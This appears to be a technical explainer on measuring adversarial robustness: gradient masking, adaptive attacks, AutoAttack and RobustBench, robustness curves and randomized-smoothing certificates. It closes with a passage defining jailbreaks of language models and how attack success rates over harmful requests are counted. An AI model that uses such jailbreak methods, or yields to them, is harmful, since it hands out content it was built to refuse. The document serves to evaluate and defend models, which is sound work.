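A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change alters the model's label. Croce and colleagues note that such proofs often greatly underestimate robustness, especially if the developers didn't train the model to make its robustness easier to prove. When they did, the bounds can be close. One such model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with over 93% for the most robust models, which have only an upper bound.

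### Masked gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without making the model any more robust, a problem researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before the classifier receives it. A tiny change in brightness then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push a pixel to the next rounded value and alter the label.

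Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and a remedy for each:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A step such as rounding has no useful gradient | Run the defence as usual, but calculate the gradient as if the step were a smooth function that resembles it |
| Random changes to the input or network make the gradient erratic | Average the gradient over many random draws |
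| A long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode | Rewrite the problem so that the search avoids the chain |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks lowered accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of their papers proposed adding.

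Adversarial training was one of the two approaches that didn't rely on masked gradients. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack. RobustBench now lists the method's original model at 44.04%, so several more years of attacks have lowered the estimate by only about three points.

Masking can also happen by accident. Suppose a classifier gives three labels scores of 10, 6 and 2, which amounts to 98% confidence in the top one. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its decisions, but the confidence is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

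### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to the level of an undefended model.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that didn't match the goal, so even a perfect search could have ended with a picture the model still labelled correctly. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude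 that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so these aren't a random sample. But they reported every defence they selected, not just their successes.

One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to a picture then make the output jump about, which ruins the gradient. These are the robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 models with this defence:

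| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 18.50% |
| The same model, with 30 restarts of a black-box search | 7.40% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, on a different model | 0.16% |

For comparison, one adversarially trained model had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 53.42%.

### AutoAttack

Since few people can design a good adaptive attack, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the previous ones:

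| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size |
| APGD with the DLR loss | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label |
| Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradient |

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and a poor choice can make the search fail. APGD starts with a large step size, twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving the step size, it resumes from the best image found so far.

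For a correctly labelled picture, the basic form of the DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order. Scores of 10, 6 and 2 give −4/8 = −0.5, and so do scores of 1,000, 600 and 200. The scaling that disables cross-entropy therefore has no effect here. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each of nine wrong labels in turn.

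Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the result was more than 10 percentage points lower.

### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 categories), and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. To keep the standard test reliable, the organisers accept only models that meet three conditions:

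- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- The model doesn't run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies a picture.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard by excluding some kinds of defence. They invite anyone with a stronger attack to submit the result, and rank each model by its lowest known figure.

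These were the leading models in mid-2026:

| Test | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Xu and colleagues, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) listed the same leaders for the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, none published after 2024. A better model may exist that nobody has submitted.

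A standard CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the progress in robustness is real. More robust models usually have somewhat lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28%. That is its AutoAttack score. A stronger attack leaves 73.10%, which puts it second. MeanSparse is an addition to Bartoldson's model, and the leaderboard includes two more additions of this kind whose apparent benefit also vanished:

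| Addition | Original model | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on Peng's model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on Rebuffi's model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under a stronger attack they scored below the original model. Every figure is an upper bound, and the original models may not have faced equally thorough attacks, so the table doesn't prove that the additions did harm, but the AutoAttack results are no longer evidence that they helped. For the Neural ODE model, the stronger test included pictures that fooled Rebuffi's original model, an obvious check for any defence added to an existing model.

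### Signs of a weak evaluation

Some results make sense only if the search is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five:

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a weak search |
|---|---|
| Many steps do no better than one step | A search that keeps improving its answer should beat a single guess, so it is probably stuck |
| Black-box search beats gradient search | A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more |
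| Random sampling finds failures that gradient search misses | A search with a direction to follow should do better than blind guessing |
| A larger budget doesn't produce more errors | Every change allowed by the small budget is also allowed by the large one |
| Error stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace a dog with a picture of a cat, so some change must succeed |

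If an attack does no better with 200 steps than with 100, the search may have finished, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether it has. The lack of improvement is a bad sign only when a long search does no better than a very short one, such as a single step.

AutoAttack checks for one of these signs. It gives a warning if Square Attack, the black-box search, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient searches have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning after Square Attack lowered the k-Winners-Take-All model's score by more than 10 points.

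The absence of warning signs doesn't show that an evaluation is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise to a network and argue that the signs don't reveal every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

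### Attacks outside the threat model

A robust accuracy of 73.71% applies only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. If someone fools the model by rotating the picture, the claim still holds because it didn't cover rotation. But Carlini and colleagues consider such results useful because they show where a defence has limited practical value.

The loss of robustness can be large. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several distance measures and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Training against small attacks can also make a model worse on other changes. In an example by Croce and colleagues, a standard model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in the heaviest fog, while three models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helps on average across the usual corruptions.

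### Do small pixel changes match any real attacker?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most work on defences against small changes to an input doesn't correspond to a real security problem. Real attackers seldom need a picture that looks identical to the original. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright filters, and their viewers can see the changes but don't mind. A malware author needs a program that still works, whether or not it resembles an earlier one.

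Being able to detect AutoAttack's pictures easily is weak evidence of safety against a white-box attacker. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack is unrealistically strong, because simple software can detect nearly all the pictures that AutoAttack produces at 8/255. But AutoAttack tries to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to fool both, and Gilmer and colleagues recall that two researchers had already broken many published detectors.

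Carlini and colleagues agree that small-change budgets are highly limited and don't perfectly match real threats. They defend these budgets because a precise budget makes a claim testable, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. They add that such robustness has uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret or adapt to new tasks.

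This defence works well for low scores. A pirate who can crop and re-film a boxing match can also alter its pixels slightly, so a filter that fails against slight alterations is not secure against that pirate. The defence works less well when the attacker can't control individual pixels, as when someone wears a disguise in front of a camera. A high score is much weaker evidence about security, because the pirate isn't limited to small changes. The owner of the boxing match would learn more from testing the filter on cropped and re-filmed videos.

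## Drawing and reading robustness curves

Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't tell anyone how a model does at 2/255 or 12/255. A robustness curve does, because it plots robust error or robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed it as a replacement for scores at a single budget. For a model f and a distance d, the curve is

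$$R(\varepsilon) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

Every test item has a smallest perturbation that makes the model label it wrongly. The size of this perturbation is zero if the model already gets the item wrong. Robust error at ε is the share of items for which this size is at most ε, so the curve of robust error against ε is the cumulative distribution of these sizes.

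Suppose that for model A the distances of five test pictures are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 9 brightness levels.

| Budget (levels) | Pictures an attacker can change to an error | Robust error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

The curve is flat between these budgets. Robust error cannot fall as the budget grows, but accuracy measured at increasing levels of text alteration can drop at one level and rise again at a higher one.

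Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, had already drawn such plots under the name "error curves". They read three numbers off each one: the clean error, the error at a small budget, and the median distance, where the curve reaches 50%. For model A the median is 3 levels. These are their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with distances in ℓ2:

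| Training | Clean error | Error at 0.1 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 4% | 54.0% | 0.09 |
| Adversarial | about 4% | 13.5% | 0.30 |
| Adversarial, with two further defences | about 4% | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At a budget of 0.1 the two further defences seem to add very little, but they nearly double the median distance.

The choice of distance can change a curve's shape. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, the smallest perturbation that causes an error on a correctly labelled item is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ1 norm of w in ℓ∞ distance, and by the ℓ2 norm of w in ℓ2 distance. With w = (3, 4) these norms are 7 and 5, so every item's ℓ2 distance is 1.4 times its ℓ∞ distance, and one curve is a stretched copy of the other. Networks have no such fixed ratio. Göpfert and colleagues constructed a curved decision boundary with all the data at the same ℓ2 distance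 from it. The ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to 100% at one budget, while the ℓ∞ curve rises in steps.

### Curves that cross

A comparison at one budget is misleading when two curves cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the robust error of small CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several distances |
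|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Among the four networks with robust training, the adversarially trained one is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only a single point, which a better attack could reverse, but it falls far behind the robust-loss network. Papers on CIFAR-10 used all of these budgets at the time, so someone who wanted to show that any of the other three methods beat margin training for several distances, or that adversarial training beat all the others, could have picked a budget that supported the claim.

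Risse and colleagues also looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, five for a few budgets, and five for a wide range.

Adding a few more budgets doesn't always solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that one classifier has lower robust error at every budget on the first list and higher robust error at every budget on the second. But since robust error can only rise as the budget grows, well-spaced budgets can sometimes settle a comparison. The robust-loss network has 73% error at 8/255, while the network with margin training for several distances has 74% at 4/255. On these measurements, the robust-loss network has lower error at every budget in between.

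A curve can also reveal that training has fitted a model to one budget. Risse and colleagues drew curves for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). Both curves change slope at about 0.1. One explanation is that training moved the decision boundaries only just past the budget, so that many pictures withstand changes of 0.1 but not slightly larger ones. Risse and colleagues call the change in slope a possible sign of overfitting. They did not find it for traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

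### Minimum-norm attacks

An ordinary PGD attack tests one budget, so a curve with 20 points takes 20 attacks. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y$$

where f_c is the model's score for label c. One run gives a distance for every picture, and these distances give the whole curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned AutoAttack's main search into an attack of this kind:

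1. Estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary from the gradient, and use it as the first budget.
2. Take a gradient step within the budget.
3. If the altered picture fools the model, shrink the budget towards the size of the smallest successful change so far. If it doesn't, enlarge the budget.
4. Repeat, adjusting the budget by less and less.

Like any attack result, this curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Combining attacks tightens it. For each picture, the tester keeps the smallest distance that any attack found:

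| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average, counting at most 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Attack Q | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Smallest | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4.0 |

Scionis and colleagues call the curve from the last row the attack frontier. The average of the distances equals the area under the robust-accuracy curve, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. They score each attack by its share of the reduction in area that the frontier achieves:

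$$\text{AOI} = \frac{A_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area of the attack}}{A_0\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area of the frontier}}$$

A₀ is clean accuracy, and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Here the attack-free area is A₀ × ε_min = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so attack P scores 2.8/3.2, or 87.5%, and attack Q scores 75%.

The study covered 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to decide how to split as many as 12,000 queries (passes through the model) among several attacks, and the other 13 to test the combined attack. It came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 test models in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on ten in ℓ∞. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets it did slightly worse than AutoAttack, matching or beating it on only five of the 13 models and leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher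 on average.

Their frontier consists only of white-box gradient attacks. If a defence masks its gradients, these attacks may all fail together, and an attack could then score close to 100% even though the measured robust accuracy is far above the true value.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries. A tester who has measured an established model with 12,000 queries can attack a new one with 4,000. If the new model's curve is already lower than the established model's everywhere, the tester can reject it, since more queries could only lower it further. This doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

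### Scoring a whole curve with one number

The area under the robust-accuracy curve gives a single score for a model. To put this score on a scale, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that matches, on each picture, the largest distance achieved by any model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the frontier.

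Suppose model B's distances for the same five pictures are 0, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Its area is 3.6, compared with 4.0 for model A. The frontier takes the larger distance for each picture (0, 4, 4, 6 and 9), which gives an area of 4.6. The index is therefore 87% for model A and 78% for model B.

If a third model with a distance of 20 on the first picture joins the pool, the frontier's area rises to 8.6. The indices of A and B fall to 47% and 42%, though neither model has changed, so an index is meaningful only with a list of the models in the pool. The order of A and B stays the same because both areas are divided by the frontier's area. Ranking the models by index is therefore the same as ranking them by average distance.

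The average conceals where on the curve a model does well. These are four results from the study, for CIFAR-10 models that it labels by number:

| Model | Distance | Accuracy under attack at the standard budget | Defense Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| C9 | ℓ2 | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| C19 | ℓ2 | 70.3% | 59.5% |

C6 has the highest ℓ∞ index of all 20 models, even though C4 does slightly better at 8/255. C9 and C19 have nearly the same ℓ2 index, but C19 is 11 points more accurate at the standard budget of 0.5, so C9 must make up for it at other budgets. C19 is therefore the better choice of the two if attacks are expected to be about 0.5. The index also applies to only one distance at a time, and C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ but 16th in ℓ2.

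As Scionis and colleagues varied the attack budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the robustness ranking under ℓ2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞ attacks. Some of this movement may not matter much. At tiny budgets the ranking is close to one by clean accuracy, and at huge budgets nearly every model's accuracy is near zero, so small differences can shift a model several places. Crossings near a budget that a real attacker might use matter more.

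The upper limit of the area can also reverse a ranking. With a limit of 4 levels, any distance above 4 counts as 4, and model B beats model A by 3.2 to 2.6. With a limit of 9, A wins by 4.0 to 3.6. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) leaves this limit to the tester, and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) points out that one kind of area score can be compared only if everyone uses the same limit. Some area scores also adjust for clean accuracy. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides the curve by its starting value, so the score measures relative change and can favour a weak model, as can the share of accuracy retained on corrupted images.

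### Budgets that change the right answer

With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A model that still labels it "cat" is then wrong, but the curve counts it as robust. The largest budget on the curve should therefore be below the size at which the correct labels start to change.

Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the two closest pictures with different labels, and treated it as the perturbation size at which accuracy and robustness come into conflict. The conflict starts at half that distance, because a perturbation of that size can turn either picture into the one midway between them. To be both accurate and robust, a classifier would have to give that midway picture both labels, which is impossible.

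| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half of it, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.88 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 |

A budget of 8/255 is therefore near the limit for the closest pair of traffic signs but well below it for CIFAR-10. These figures are optimistic because a picture can come to look like a dog without matching any dog in the dataset.

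*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found that this already happens at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their best model got 2,629 of 10,000 pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled those altered pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, some with no clear object and others with a clear object of the wrong class. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

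Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, assuming they got right every picture that the model did. The estimate is based on only three team members, who also misread some of the unaltered pictures, so the attack didn't cause every mistake. Even so, part of the gap between 73.7% and 100% is probably impossible to close.

A model can also get a high provable robustness score by ignoring changes it should respond to, even when the proof is correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST model with a provable robust accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. They altered digits within that budget so that people would read them as different digits. People changed their answer for 37% of the digits altered by software and 88%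 of those altered by hand. The model's labels matched people's answers for only 60% of the software-altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones.

This happened below 0.44, half the smallest distance between MNIST classes. A safer way to set the limit is to have people label pictures altered at several budgets. Asking whether they notice a change isn't enough, because a picture with visible noise can still clearly show a cat. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people spotted over 80% of the altered images at 8/255. The Defense Optimality Index has no such limit and counts every budget up to the one at which the defence frontier reaches zero, so a model can gain credit for keeping its answer after the correct answer has changed.

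### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it works with a network of any size. The idea is to replace a classifier's answer with the result of a vote among many noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a base classifier on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
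2. For a test picture, make 100 noisy copies, classify them and note the most common label.
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives that label. The chance that the true probability is below p is at most 0.1%.
5. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

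The certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the result of the vote. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the probit is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. To give a sense of scale, a change of size 1 could alter 100 pixel values by about 25 levels each.

The proof considers the base classifier for which an attack would work best. Moving the picture by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share p of the original cloud, the worst has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share falls to

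$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of size 1 lowers the share, in the worst case, to 63%, which is still a majority. At 1.16 the share reaches 50%, so the guarantee ends there. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. A real network is seldom the worst case, so its true radius is often larger.

This formula also assumes that a single rival label gets all the remaining votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a version using the runner-up's share can certify pictures on which the top label gets less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5, a top label with 45% and a runner-up with 20% give a radius of 0.18, while the simpler formula gives no radius. To use this version, a tester has to estimate both shares reliably.

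### Why certified curves drop to zero

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test items that the smoothed model labels correctly with a radius of at least r. Plotted against r, it is a lower bound on the robust-accuracy curve. It often falls gradually and then drops to zero, because the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound p is only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is:

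| Noisy copies | Largest lower bound p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A model that gives every picture the same label would have the same limits, even though no attack could change its answer. The drop to zero therefore gives no information about the model, and adding copies shifts it only slowly. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify a single ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies.

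The limit can also be used to check published numbers. Cohen and colleagues report 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 and list σ as 0.5, but the largest radius that can be certified with that σ and 100,000 copies is 1.91. The figure almost certainly comes from σ = 1, for which a later evaluation of the same training method found 19.4%.

Some researchers try to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each picture, calculates the effect of the noise directly, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. Such a result is a guarantee only if the proof also covers the approximation error.

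More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise. With plain noise training on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 gives a certified accuracy of 81.3% at radius 0 and 0% at radius 1, while σ = 1 gives 51.5% at radius 0 and 23.8% at radius 1.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which classifies by vote. Someone who runs the base classifier once per picture instead, to save time, has no guarantee. Even with the vote, there is up to a 0.1% chance for each picture that the radius is too large.

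In use, the model has to hold a vote for every prediction, though a smaller vote is enough. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' model took 0.15 seconds per prediction on ImageNet and abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who can't change the winner may still be able to make the vote close enough that the model often abstains, which could be a successful attack on a system that has to give an answer.

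### The trouble with average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a certified curve by the average certified radius, which counts wrong answers as a radius of zero. This average is the area under the certified curve, so it hides the same things as the area under any other robustness curve. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also has a problem those other areas don't share.

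The comparison is between two classifiers on a balanced two-class test with σ = 1. One is useless because it always gives the same label. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every picture.

| Noisy copies | Always the same label | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier always ranks higher. With 100,000 copies, its average radius is about 1.9, while the other classifier's can never exceed 1.28, the probit of 0.9. The useless classifier is wrong on half the pictures, but only the sampling limits its radius on the other half.

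The cause is the steepness of the probit near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 0.76. A researcher can therefore improve the average more easily by making easy pictures slightly safer than by getting hard ones right. Sun and colleagues tested this by deliberately neglecting hard pictures. They discarded them during training, showed the network the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still cause errors on those. The results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 include CAT-RS, the best earlier method:

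| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard pictures | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Neglecting hard pictures gave the best average radius and the worst accuracy at radius zero. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real, and someone who fears large attacks might accept the loss of accuracy at radius zero, but the average doesn't show that loss. Seven papers in their survey claimed a best result based on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

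Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over several values of σ. This compares training methods fairly, but the resulting curve doesn't describe any single model. On CIFAR-10 it would combine the 81.3% at radius zero from σ = 0.25 with the 23.8% at radius 1 from σ = 1, and a user has to choose between them. If the number of copies varies between studies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test pictures, from which a reader can work out the radii for any number of copies.

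### Reading a plot with both bounds

A certified curve and an attack curve bracket a model's true robust accuracy only if both describe that model and use the same distance metric. Cohen and colleagues plotted certified curves for smoothed models with an attack curve for an undefended one, so their plot compares different models instead of bracketing the accuracy of one. Wherever a certified curve is above the attack curve, the smoothed model is more robust, because its lower bound exceeds the undefended model's upper bound.

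*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy for detectors of network attacks. Accuracy under attack was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 points, and the paper attributes the large gap to a cautious bound from only 200 noisy copies. But the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget and the certificates an ℓ2 radius, so the two don't bound the same quantity. The attacks were also designed against a different model, which may have made them weak. Even two certified curves can be incomparable. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) certified one sound classifier at 65.5% with noise added to the raw waveform and at 68.4% with noise added to a processed version of the sound. The same radius represents a different amount of change in each representation, so the higher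 figure isn't evidence of greater robustness.

Here is an invented example that meets the conditions. Distances are in ℓ2. The smoothed model uses σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, and is compared with an ordinary network that has no certificate.

| Budget | Smoothed model, certified | Smoothed model, under attack | Rival, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 56% | 52% |
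| 1.0 | 30% | 43% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 31% | 8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 22% | 2% |

Without an attack, the rival is clearly better. At a budget of 1.0, the smoothed model is more robust, because it gets at least 30% right and the rival at most 24%. The true curves must therefore cross between 0 and 1.0. At 0.5, we can't tell which model is more robust. The smoothed model has the higher measured accuracy under attack, but its true accuracy could be as low as 46% and the rival's as high as 52%. A stronger attack on the rival might settle the question.

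At a radius of 2.0, the certified accuracy is zero only because 100,000 noisy copies of each input can't certify a radius above 1.91. The smoothed model's true robust accuracy there could be anything up to 22%. Using a million copies would raise the limit to 2.17 and might raise the lower bound at 2.0 above the rival's 2%.

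## Comparing attack success rates of language models

For image classifiers, a perturbation budget is meant to keep the attacker from altering an image so much that its correct label changes. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models have no such natural limit. If a model should never explain how to build a bomb, it should refuse however someone words the request, so a long and strange prompt is as valid an attack as a slightly altered one.

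Budgets still work for narrower language tasks. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines an attack as a text that changes the model's output while staying within a distance ε of the original, often based on similarity of meaning. For general-purpose models, researchers usually report an attack success rate instead. Most of their studies concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

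Despite its name, the rate usually counts goals, not attacks. A goal is typically one harmful request. If a tester collects up to K responses for each of n requests, then

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the judge accepts at least one of the } K \text{ responses to request } i\}$$

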